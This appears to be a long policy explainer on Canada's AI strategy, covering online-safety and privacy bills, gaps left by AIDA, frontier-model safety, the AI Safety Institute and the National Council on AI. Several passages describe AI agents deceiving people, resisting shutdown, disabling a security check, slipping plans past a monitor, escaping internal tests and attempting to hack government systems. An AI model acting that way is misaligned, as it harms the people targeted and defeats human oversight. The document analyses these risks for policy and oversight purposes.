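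The bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as an earlier online harms bill that also lapsed, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*. They are:

- intimate images shared without consent
- sexual exploitation of children
- material that encourages children to harm themselves
- bullying of children
- hatred
- incitement to violence
- violent extremism or terrorism

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes rules specific to chatbots, including a duty to intervene in crises and a ban on posing as humans. These are sensible protections, since a lonely or suicidal teenager may spend hours with a chatbot that seems to care.

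Two tragedies in British Columbia have shaped the debate. Amanda Todd, a teenager, died by suicide in 2012 after a man blackmailed her online and other students bullied her. The second was a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent content months before the shooting but hadn't alerted the police. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee, although he was discussing online hate, not chatbots.

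A duty to intervene in crises would help in a case like Tumbler Ridge only if it covered threats to others as well as self-harm. It would also need a clear threshold for calling the police. If the threshold is too low, companies will report thousands of people who are only writing crime novels or venting.

The bill shares one of AIDA's main weaknesses. Which chatbots count as "regulated" will depend largely on future regulations, according to BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed supports the platform rules but calls the chatbot rules too narrow, too vague and poorly matched to how companies build AI systems. The same model can answer questions in a famous app, a small company's customer service window and a toy, so rules for major chatbots could miss many of the other chatbots that children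 encounter.

Most of the public argument is about a different part of the bill, which bans children under 16 from having social media accounts. A platform could get an exemption once the regulator approved its safety plan, so some Liberal MPs call it an "earned exemption model". Geist (2026) objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill sets no criteria or timeline for an exemption. The ban could also start before the regulator is ready to grant one.

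In that case, platforms would have to check the age of millions of users for a ban that might later stop applying to them. They could approve most adults based on their posting history, but people who seem close to 16 would need photo ID or a face scan. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the regulator can assess safety plans. A delay seems clearly better, because it would avoid many of the checks while keeping the ban.

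### What happens when AI rejects a job applicant?

Suppose a bank in Toronto uses software to screen job applications. The software scores each résumé by comparing it with those of past employees, a method that McMillan's *Legal Risks Associated with Automated Hiring Tools in Canada* describes. It rejects a woman who took two years off work, because few of the bank's successful employees had such a gap.

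**Under PIPEDA**, she can ask the bank what information it holds about her and have any mistakes corrected. PIPEDA covers her because banks are federally regulated, but it gives her no specific right to learn why the software rejected her. If she complains, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but can't fine the bank or order it to make them.

**Under AIDA**, as amended, hiring software would have been a high-impact system. Its maker would have had to check for bias before selling it, and might have noticed that penalizing career gaps disadvantages mothers. That could have saved her application without any action from her. But AIDA itself would have given her no way to sue and no right to an explanation, which was in the privacy part of C-27.

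Under C-36, the bank would have to disclose that it uses such software. If she asked, it would have to explain in plain language what information the program used, where it came from and the main reasons for the result. She could then write to an employee with the power to review the decision. Lawyers interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation* expect these rights to cover decisions about who advances in the interview process.

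A bank couldn't avoid C-36's rules by having a manager approve its software's choices, because the bill covers technology that "assists" human judgment as well as technology that replaces it. Québec's existing rule covers only decisions made exclusively by automated processing, according to the law firm Ogletree.

C-36 still wouldn't guarantee her a fair result. The employee would have to be able to review the decision but could reach the same conclusion after a quick look. The bank would also have 30 days, and sometimes 60, to answer her request, and it might have filled the job by then. The explanation could be more useful as evidence for a human rights complaint, since bias is very hard to prove without knowing how the software works.

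C-36 wouldn't cover most job applicants, because it applies to employment only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines, railways and telecoms, which employ roughly 6 percent of Canadian workers. If hiring software rejected someone who applied to a supermarket in Ontario, C-36 wouldn't help her. AIDA might have, because it would have regulated the software as well as the employer.

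### What do the new bills leave out?

The main difference is that AIDA would have regulated AI systems, whereas C-36 regulates personal information and C-34 regulates certain online services. An AI system that uses no personal information and is neither a major chatbot nor a social media platform falls outside both bills.

| What AIDA covered, including the 2023 amendments | What the new bills offer |
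| --- | --- |
| Risk assessments for all high-impact AI | Safety plans for platforms and chatbots, and privacy assessments for some uses of data |
| Checks for biased output | No general duty to check |
| Monitoring of safeguards after release | No general duty outside platforms and chatbots |
| Reports to government of serious harm from AI | Under C-36, reports of data breaches only |
| A public description of each high-impact system | A general account of systems that make significant decisions about people |
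| Orders to stop using a dangerous AI system | Under C-36, orders to follow privacy law |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Rules for some chatbots, but not for models as such |
| An offence of knowingly releasing seriously harmful AI | No equivalent |

Existing laws partly fill some of these gaps. Regulators of medical devices, cars and financial services can already act against a dangerous product, whether or not it contains AI. Human rights law bans discrimination by software as well as by people. A general AI law might have duplicated some of these protections.

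AIDA's bias checks and incident reports are harder to replace with existing laws, which mostly depend on someone noticing a problem and complaining. A biased hiring tool can reject thousands of people who each think they had bad luck. The government could require checks for a few uses, such as hiring, lending and housing, without reviving the rest of AIDA. For the most capable models, the government relies mainly on voluntary evaluation and certification instead of legal duties.

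The government also plans a criminal offence for sexual deepfakes and measures against AI-generated deception in elections. It is reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information. The review could be especially useful because AIDA didn't cover the government's own AI systems and C-36 doesn't either.

### Who should enforce privacy law?

C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who has enforced PIPEDA from the beginning, to the regulator that C-34 creates. This transfer has been more controversial than the new privacy rights.

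The enlarged body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, would have five members chosen by cabinet, one of whom would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains that this commissioner would investigate complaints and propose penalties and orders, while the wider commission would review contested cases. Companies and complainants could then appeal to the Federal Court.

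In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist (2026) calls the change a "serious downgrade in independence". The Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, whose appointment both houses approve and who reports directly to them. The new commission would report through a minister. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia objects that this minister would be Solomon, who is also supposed to attract AI investment. Critics made a similar complaint about AIDA's commissioner.

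Geist also found no other democracy that has one body regulate both private-sector privacy and online harms. Britain and Australia have separate regulators that coordinate where their work overlaps, and the European Union requires an independent data protection authority in every member country. Geist asks whether the change could threaten the EU decision that lets companies transfer personal data to Canada more easily. Losing that decision would be expensive for companies with European customers, so the government should get an answer before it passes the bill.

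David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, considers the change unnecessarily risky, according to the title of *Episode 275* of Geist's podcast, Law Bytes.

The government's main reply is that privacy and online safety overlap. Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* reports that one official cited children's data as an example, since a platform designed for children should also collect less information about them. A single regulator could look at both problems at once and wouldn't give a company conflicting instructions. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports that some experts have praised the plan.

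Cabinet appointments don't necessarily make a regulator obey the government either. Cabinet also appoints the members of the CRTC, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. In the new commission, the privacy commissioner would not be allowed to take part in reviewing their own decisions, and the court appeal is another check.

These answers are reasonable, but they don't explain why the Privacy Commissioner's office has to be eliminated. C-27 would have given that office stronger powers and created a separate tribunal to impose fines. Most privacy cases also have little to do with online harms, since the law covers how banks, insurers and shops handle data. The overlap seems a fairly weak argument for merging the two regulators, though a good one for having them cooperate.

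The commission would also have to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation when it enforces privacy law. This could mean going easier on a small company that made an honest mistake. But a minister could also cite the clause to argue for leniency towards a company the government is promoting or partly owns, which makes the commission's independence more important.

### When would the new laws take effect?

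C-34 is further along. MPs debated it in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill then has to return to the full House and pass the Senate. The Liberals have a majority in the House, so they can probably pass it there in the form they choose.

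C-36 has moved more slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading, the first main debate on a bill, with no activity over the summer. In September, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that its outcome would depend on the fall session.

Passing C-36 first wouldn't bring the new rights any closer, because the bill adds privacy to the work of a regulator that doesn't exist until C-34 becomes law. Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, sets out seven steps:

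1. C-34 receives royal assent, the final approval that makes a bill law.
2. Cabinet formally establishes the commission, with no deadline for doing so.
3. Cabinet appoints members, and the commission hires staff and starts writing its rules. Officials expect this to take 12 to 18 months.
4. Cabinet adds privacy to the commission's mandate.
5. Cabinet brings the new privacy act into force and repeals PIPEDA's privacy rules.
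6. Cabinet chooses the privacy commissioner, and the commission sets up a privacy division.
7. Cabinet writes the regulations that some of the new rights need, such as the right to move data from one company to another.

PIPEDA would remain in force and the Privacy Commissioner would stay in charge during the transition, officials said in BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. People would keep their existing protection but would have to wait for any improvements.

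If C-34 passes by June 2027, which is fairly optimistic, the regulator would be ready in the second half of 2028. Limits on surveillance pricing are therefore unlikely before 2029. Cabinet could legally bring the new rules into force sooner, but the regulator would not be ready to enforce them.

Geist expects no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later. That may be slightly too pessimistic for the simplest rights, such as the right to an explanation of an automated decision. Cabinet could take the fourth, fifth and sixth steps within a few weeks of each other, so those rights could start in 2029 if there are no delays. The assessments for data leaving Canada may take longer because they have to follow requirements that the government hasn't written yet.

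If the ban on under-16 accounts starts soon after C-34 passes, platforms and verification companies could be collecting ID documents and face scans a year or more before the stronger privacy law applies to them. C-34 would at least require the regulator to consult the Privacy Commissioner about age-verification technology, but Geist reports that C-36 would later repeal that requirement.

The next federal election is due by October 2029, so a different government may make some of these decisions. C-36 sets no deadline for bringing the privacy act into force, so a new cabinet could choose not to do so without asking Parliament to repeal anything. MPs could prevent this by adding a fixed start date. They could also leave private-sector privacy with the existing commissioner, so that C-36 would no longer have to wait for C-34.

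## What does the strategy do about the risks of the most capable AI models?

The strategy funds research and testing, but no current or planned Canadian law would require the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities, report an accident or shut it down. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

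This gap looks worse than it did when the strategy launched. In September 2026, a research firm reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Ministers have since put most of their effort into a proposed international safety board.

### What are the safety measures?

AI for All lists most of its safety measures under its first pillar and research on safe models under its fifth. Only one of these measures has a stated budget.

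| Measure | New money | What ISED promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models |
| Work with frontier companies and allies | No figure | Protect people and critical systems from cyber and national security threats |
| AI transparency | No figure | Work on tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content |
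| Canada Trusted AI Certification | No figure | Help people identify trustworthy products |
| Standards Council of Canada's AI Program | Renewal, no figure | Shape global standards and support testing and certification |
| Security research with police and intelligence agencies | No figure | Test and deploy Canadian tools against fraud, extortion and cyberattacks |
| Safe-by-design models | No figure | Support research on Canadian models "built with safety at their core" |

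ISED also mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but none of its key actions sets up a reporting system or requires companies to use one.

Several of these measures have little to do with frontier risks. A watermark can help someone recognise a fake video, for example, but it won't stop a model from finding a security flaw in a power company's software.

### What does the Canadian AI Safety Institute do?

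The government launched the institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years from that year's budget. It is part of ISED and has two research streams. CIFAR runs one for academic researchers, and the National Research Council runs the other, for projects the government chooses.

The strategy also calls for the institute to evaluate models. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, testers try to get around the model's safeguards, give it a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. They repeat the test many times because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The results help officials judge whether the model would let an amateur carry out an attack that used to take an expert.

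Evaluations are most useful before a model's release, when the developer can still fix problems easily. Britain's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Canadian institute has no legal right to such access, so it relies on companies to grant it voluntarily. The strategy doesn't report how many people the institute employs or which models it has tested, so outsiders can't easily judge how much testing it can do.

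The new $50 million matches the institute's original budget. If the government spreads it over five years, the institute will get an extra $10 million a year. That could pay for about 50 specialists at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the team that became its institute. Canada's planned investment in Cohere is up to 32 times as large as the institute's new funding.

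A small institute can partly make up for this by sharing work. On 13 October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership, which commits their two institutes to cooperate. The institutes plan to share information about frontier risks and good evaluation methods, work on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Agreeing to "explore" exchanges is a weak commitment, but they could be valuable because Canadian staff would learn from people who have already tested unreleased models. Canada also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which has run joint tests.

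In Canada, the investment deal commits Cohere to keep working with the institute, but Cohere's models lag behind those of the leading developers and are probably not the ones that most need testing.

### How does certification differ from a legal duty?

A company usually has to apply for certification. An assessor then checks its product against a standard, and the company can display a label if the product passes. A company that fails or never applies can normally still sell its product. A legal duty, by contrast, applies to every company within its scope, whether or not it wants to be checked, and a regulator can punish violations.

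Certification could still be useful for ordinary products. A dental office can't test whether a scheduling assistant protects patients' data, so a credible label would help. The government could make the label matter more by requiring it for federal contracts. ISED hasn't said who will do the assessments, what they will cover or when the program will start.

Certification is a poor tool for frontier risks, though. The developer of a dangerous model can skip certification, and the model may harm people who never chose to use it. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate can become outdated within months. Some standards apply more to the company than to the model. ISO/IEC 42001, a leading international standard for AI management, covers how an organisation runs its AI projects, so a company can meet it and still build a model that is good at hacking.

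Watermarking has a similar limit. A developer can hide a pattern in an image's pixels or make a text model favour certain words, so that software can recognise the output. But people can often weaken the pattern by editing the image or rewording the text, and scammers can choose a model that doesn't add one. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, while ISED promises only to "work on" the subject.

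### Would any Canadian rule bind a frontier developer?

Canada plans no rules specifically for frontier models. Bill C-34 would require OpenAI to write a safety plan for ChatGPT if the regulations cover the chatbot, but this duty would apply to the service, not the underlying model. CPA Ontario pointed out that the strategy gives little detail about its "pragmatic regulation".

The EU's AI Act goes much further. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

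| Question | Canada, including planned laws | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer test for severe risks? | No | Yes, including tests that try to make the model misbehave |
| Must it report serious incidents? | No, apart from breaches of personal data | Yes, to the Commission's AI Office |
| Can the government take a dangerous model off the market? | No specific power | Yes, the Commission can require a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
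| What is the maximum fine? | None for these failures | 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules have gaps too. Developers do most of the testing themselves. The act also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a company's internal test.

Canadians get some benefit from the EU's rules because a developer that fixes a model for Europe will usually sell the same version in Canada. But those rules require the developer to report incidents to the EU, not to the Canadian government.

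Other Canadian laws help only a little. Criminal law bans hacking, but prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult if an AI agent broke in without anyone telling it to. Victims can sue a developer for negligence, but only after the damage has happened.

### What is LawZero trying to build?

Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Prime Minister's AI council, founded the Montréal nonprofit LawZero in 2025. Its goal is to build AI that can oversee companies' AI agents.

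Bengio calls the design Scientist AI. Companies train most agents to achieve goals, and an agent may learn that deceiving people or resisting shutdown helps it succeed. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would come up with several explanations for what it observes, weigh them by the evidence and estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to speed up its booking system, and the agent proposes turning off a security check. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that turning it off would cause serious harm. If the estimate were 3 percent and the hospital's limit were 1 percent, Scientist AI would block the action and alert a person.

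The idea is promising but hard to carry out. Scientist AI has to understand the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, or a clever agent could get a harmful plan past it. It also has to be fast and cheap enough to check thousands of actions, and raise few enough false alarms that users don't switch it off. Even if it works, frontier companies would have to choose to use it or be required to by law.

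LawZero started with about US$30 million from philanthropists, a small fraction of what Canada plans to invest in Cohere. ISED presents the two organisations side by side as "Canada at the frontier", but gives no funding figure for LawZero. ISED's promise to support safe-by-design models could eventually lead to a grant for LawZero. LawZero also gets some indirect help, because it grew out of Mila, which receives federal money.

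### What has the government said since the AI incidents?

AI agents tried to get into Library and Archives Canada's systems on 8 May and 9 June 2026, according to the AI research firm Transluce. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that Transluce told the government on 28 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security replied the next day that it had "no indication" that anyone had compromised government systems.

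Transluce didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched earlier activity it had traced to the company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*. Transluce's warning reached Ottawa nearly 16 weeks after the second attempt. Requiring the developer to report the attempts could have shortened that delay if the developer knew what its agents were doing.

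A more serious case followed at the end of November, when the government said it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks that apparently involved AI tools, and warned that some public websites and services might go offline, according to The Associated Press' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Slashdot's *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Britain and the European Commission had already disclosed similar attacks. Rules for frontier developers might not have prevented this attack, since criminals and foreign spies can use models that anyone can download. Better network security would help whichever model the attackers used.

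Solomon's main answer to these risks is international cooperation. In September he discussed a global AI safety organisation with other G7 ministers (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said the world needed such a body very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

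He has compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board agrees on standards but can't force banks to follow them, so each country's regulators apply them. A similar board for AI would work only if its members had regulators with power over AI developers, and Canada has no such regulator. Passing a domestic law first would make Canada's proposal more convincing.

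Canada has also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. In the text, available in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and have ways to shut down models, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise may go further than EU law.

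Governments also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to give whistleblowers secure channels. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards, overseen by national authorities. Canada can't deliver much of that unless it gives some authority the power to enforce such standards.

The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the pledge by 10 November, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

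In an earlier, tougher appeal, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Carney signed an international statement on AI safety around then, probably this one. If so, he has endorsed mandatory testing, which his government hasn't proposed for Canada.

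### Is the plan too weak, or would more rules slow adoption?

Critics called the strategy's safety content thin. A CTV News story carried by BNN Bloomberg reported at the launch that the plan lacked details on how it would protect Canadians. Helen Hayes of McGill University said it offered young people "remarkably little" concrete protection beyond literacy programs and a promise of legislation, according to SamSearch's *Canada Allocates $2.3B to Advance National AI Strategy and Drive Economic Growth*. Six days after the launch, the government partly addressed Hayes's criticism by tabling Bill C-34, but the bill does little about the risks of the most capable models.

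After the Library and Archives incident, BetaKit's *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?* (2026) argued that the federal government had said plenty about adopting AI and much less about making it safe. It dismissed the government's safety moves as "diffuse allusions to cooperation and dialogue" and noted that a stability board would need both the US and China. In November, Solomon said Canadians' safety was the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

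By contrast, some members of the government's task force worried that broad rules would slow Canadian companies and barely affect foreign ones. Canada is also a small market, so a developer might delay releasing a model there to avoid extra paperwork. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

These are good arguments against a broad law that covers every business using AI. They are much weaker against a narrow law for the few companies that build frontier models, because businesses that only use AI would have no reports to file. Canada could start by requiring frontier developers to send the federal government the same incident reports they already have to send the EU. That would cost them very little and give the Safety Institute information it now has to ask for.

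## What is the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, and what can it do?

The National Council on AI is a 13-member group that advises Prime Minister Mark Carney and his government on how AI for All should develop. It can't spend money, write rules or give orders to departments, so its influence depends on whether Carney and his ministers take its advice.

Carney's personal involvement could make the council more useful than Canada's earlier AI advisory bodies. But many members have a stake in the decisions they advise on, and outsiders know very little about the council's work. By early December 2026, news outlets had not reported any of its meetings or advice.

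### What is its job?

Carney announced the council on 2 October 2026, four months after the strategy. Its mandate covers faster AI adoption, national champions and sovereign infrastructure, as well as making the technology safer, protecting democracy and spreading its benefits, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The council can also suggest new partnerships and AI missions.

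A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and cabinet, supports the council. Ministers and departments "remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation". If the council recommended a different adoption target, AI minister Evan Solomon could reject it, but he would have to defend that choice in Parliament. This is sensible because voters can't remove the council's members, but it also lets ministers cite only the advice they agree with. The public could tell whether ministers were doing this only if the council's advice were published.

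### Who are the members?

The government's announcement lists only names, so the details below come mainly from *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026), *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026), and *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* (Dino, 2026).

| Member | Main post | Other relevant ties |
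| --- | --- | --- |
| Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder of Creative Destruction Lab, a startup program | Co-founded the AI investor Intrepid Growth Partners |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero | Founded Mila |
| Sanja Fidler | Chief executive of Veeda AI, which develops models to control physical AI | University of Toronto professor, former Nvidia lab leader |
| John Graham | Chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests Canadians' public pension money | Potential investor in AI companies and data centres |
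| Gillian Hadfield | Professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University | Part-time researcher at Google, OpenAI adviser from 2018 to 2023 |
| Jordan Jacobs | Managing partner of Radical Ventures | Early investor in Cohere and Waabi |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at McKinsey | McKinsey sells advice on AI |
| Valérie Pisano | Chief executive of Mila | Mila receives federal money |
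| Thomas Pitfield | Senator | Carney's former principal secretary |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser | Long career in government |
| Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada | Banking |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare | Cloudflare is an American internet services company |
| Patrick Pichette | Chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada | Former Google finance chief and Inovia Capital partner |

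Pichette is an ex officio member, which means the seat comes with the job.

The council has plenty of expertise. Bengio and Hadfield know AI safety and governance well, and Thomas can judge how a foreign government might exploit Canada's dependence on that country's technology. Agrawal, Graham and Jacobs know what investors look for, which matters if the government wants private investment to follow public funding.

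Two council members, Agrawal and Pichette, also helped to shape the strategy by sitting on the 2025 task force. Agrawal recommended "moonshot" AI projects that would lead to wider infrastructure, according to Riehl. The strategy's AI missions are fairly similar. Pichette wanted Canada to become the world's lowest-cost provider of safe data-centre infrastructure, which would be difficult while electricity is scarce.

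### How serious are the conflicts of interest?

Jacobs's position shows the problem most clearly. The council advises on national champions, and Radical Ventures was an early investor in Cohere. On 29 October, less than four weeks after Carney named the council, the government agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. If Radical still owns shares, it benefits when a large new investor supports Cohere's valuation. The deal was probably well advanced by the time Jacobs joined, and no public evidence shows that the council discussed it. But Cohere may need more money or federal contracts, so the issue could easily come up again.

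Researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Headlines linked in Riehl's article report $300 million in Canadian and German backing for LawZero, which started with roughly US$30 million, and talks on new federal funding for Mila. Bengio may be right that Canada should spend more on safe AI, but recommending this could benefit his own organisation.

Pichette's agency, Digital Transformation Canada, is supposed to improve how Ottawa buys technology and to help Canadian AI companies by buying from them, according to *Carney names AI council to advance Canada’s AI strategy* (Hislop, 2026). On the council, Pichette will sit with investors whose companies may want those contracts. Regular contact could help the agency learn what Canadian companies can offer, but competitors without a seat on the council don't get the same chance.

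These ties aren't a good reason to keep investors and founders off the council. Canada's AI industry is small, and a council with no connections to it would know much less. It would be better for members to disclose their interests publicly and leave the room when the council discusses a company or institute they have a stake in.

The federal Conflict of Interest Act covers ministers, their staff and most cabinet appointees, so whether it applies to a council member depends on how the government formally appointed that person. Pitfield also has to follow the Senate's ethics code. The government could remove much of the doubt by publishing the rules for the council, a list of members' interests and a record of when members recused themselves.

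### What does Carney's "active role" mean?

The Prime Minister's Office said Carney would "play an active role in setting the council's agenda", particularly where departments' mandates overlap, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). The office argued that government action "must match the speed of AI".

Many of the strategy's hardest problems involve several departments. On the sovereign cloud, for example, Solomon is responsible for AI policy, Shared Services Canada runs the procurement, and the Treasury Board oversees the rules for federal data. An adviser to one minister can't do much when another minister disagrees. The Prime Minister can settle such a dispute, so advice that reaches him directly is more likely to be acted on.

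But Carney's involvement makes the council less independent of the government. He chose the members and helps decide what they discuss, and his department supplies the staff. One member used to be his principal secretary, and another runs an agency he announced in September. Riehl is sceptical too, reporting that the council will provide what the Prime Minister's Office "claims will be independent advice".

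Members can still disagree with Carney. Bengio publicly urged Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and most of the others have careers that don't depend on the government. The greater danger is that awkward subjects never reach the agenda. Whether the council gets to discuss mandatory testing of frontier models would be a good indication, since the government has no plans to require it in Canada. Letting any three members add a topic to the agenda would protect the council's independence without reducing Carney's interest in it.

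### How does it fit with the other advisory bodies?

According to BNN Bloomberg, the National Council is at least the fourth AI advisory council the Liberal government has appointed. Including the safety group and the task force, the total is six bodies, five of which are still active.

| Body | What it covers | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory Council on AI | Canada's strengths in AI, economic growth and Canadian values | 2019 |
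| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | Risks from developing and using AI | After November 2024 |
| AI Strategy Task Force (finished) | Recommendations for the new strategy | September 2025 |
| AI and Labour Advisory Council | Effects on workers and rules that affect them | First met on 5 October 2026 |
| National Council on AI | The whole strategy | 2 October 2026 |
| Advisory Council on AI and Culture | Creative industries | First met on 19 November 2026 |

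ISED writes that the National Council will "build on, rather than replace" the 2019 council and the safety group. The department's overview of federal AI advisory bodies leaves out the labour and culture councils.

The 2019 council overlaps most with the new one. A spokesperson for Carney's office said the older council focuses more on technical advice to the minister, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif» au sein du nouveau conseil* (2026). But ISED's *Meeting summaries* show that in June 2025 the older council discussed AI in the public service and Canada's G7 agenda. Neither subject is very technical, and both involve several departments. The government could give the older council a narrower job or merge it with the new one.

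The safety group's work also overlaps with the National Council's mandate to make AI safer, but they could divide the work fairly easily, with the safety group studying particular risks and the National Council advising on which laws or spending should follow.

The labour council is meant to be a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry", according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. It brings together representatives of 12 unions, Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli and Senator Hassan Yussuff. At the first meeting, CUPE (2026), the public employees' union, asked the government to:

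- ban continuous surveillance of workers and monitoring during breaks or after hours
- ban facial, biometric and emotion recognition at work
- stop employers from using automated systems to discipline or fire people
- require employers to notify and consult unions before they introduce AI
- improve Employment Insurance for people who lose their jobs

CUPE wants the privacy changes in Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced, so its advice on privacy has reached the right minister. Employment Insurance, however, is another minister's responsibility. Carney wants the National Council to consider this kind of overlap, but the unions that raised it don't have a seat there.

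The culture council grew out of a summit in Banff, Alberta, in March 2026. It will advise on carrying out the strategy in the creative industries, and its members will rotate as new questions come up, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). The department lists 12 members, from the Directors Guild of Canada to the game company Ubisoft's research lab. Cole's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (2026) gives the total as 14, perhaps counting the two ministers.

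The culture council's advice could easily conflict with the National Council's. For example, the culture council might recommend that AI companies pay for the books and music they train on, which would raise costs for the Canadian companies the National Council is supposed to help grow. The government hasn't explained publicly how it would reconcile competing advice, although Carney could put such a dispute on the National Council's agenda.

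### Who is missing?

None of the 13 members works mainly for a union, a community group, an Indigenous organisation or a privacy regulator. LawZero and Mila are nonprofits, but they do AI research and don't represent people affected by AI. Hadfield, who studies how law should govern AI, is probably the closest to an advocate for legal protections.

Some of these groups do have seats on other councils. Unions are represented on the labour council, and the culture council includes Jonathan Dewar of the First Nations Information Governance Centre. But each of those councils advises ministers on one subject, while investors and AI founders advise the Prime Minister on the whole strategy. Adding one person each from the labour and culture councils would reduce this imbalance without making the group unwieldy.

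Critics raised similar concerns about the 2025 task force. The law professor Teresa Scassa argued that risks to culture, the environment and the workforce deserved more attention, CKOM reported. Culture and workers now have their own councils, but the environment doesn't, even though power supply is one of the main constraints on the strategy's data centres.

A coalition of social-sector leaders asked for a Civil Society and Communities Council to work alongside the task force, according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. It also wanted each AI recommendation to undergo a "Public Benefit and Equity Test" of its effects on communities, workers and the environment. None of the six bodies matches the proposed council. The test might be more useful than another advisory body, since officials would have to consider these effects no matter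 how they chose their advisers.

The task force also shows why it is better to get the membership right at the start. One of the 60 people who signed the letter about the task force's lack of Black members wrote in Policy Options (2025) that the late addition of a student suggested "a reactive gesture". A member who joins late, without relevant experience and in response to a complaint, will find it harder to influence the others.

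### What can outsiders learn about its work?

The public knows who belongs to the National Council, what it is supposed to advise on and which department supports it, but not what it has recommended, if anything, or whether ministers have acted on its advice. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because members may discuss security weaknesses or companies' plans. They may also speak more frankly if their criticism of a minister stays private.

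The 2019 council shows that an advisory body can publish a fair amount about its discussions without revealing who said what. According to its summaries, members worried in February 2023 that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act put too little emphasis on the misuse of AI after its release. In April some suggested taxes on systems that replace people, and in November members proposed incentives for companies to demonstrate that their AI was safe. Researchers can compare this advice with what the government later did.

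ISED posted summaries of five council meetings in 2023, none in 2024 and one in 2025. As of August 2026, the latest summary was from June 2025, before the government named the task force. Either the council stopped meeting while officials wrote the new strategy, or ISED stopped publishing summaries of its meetings.

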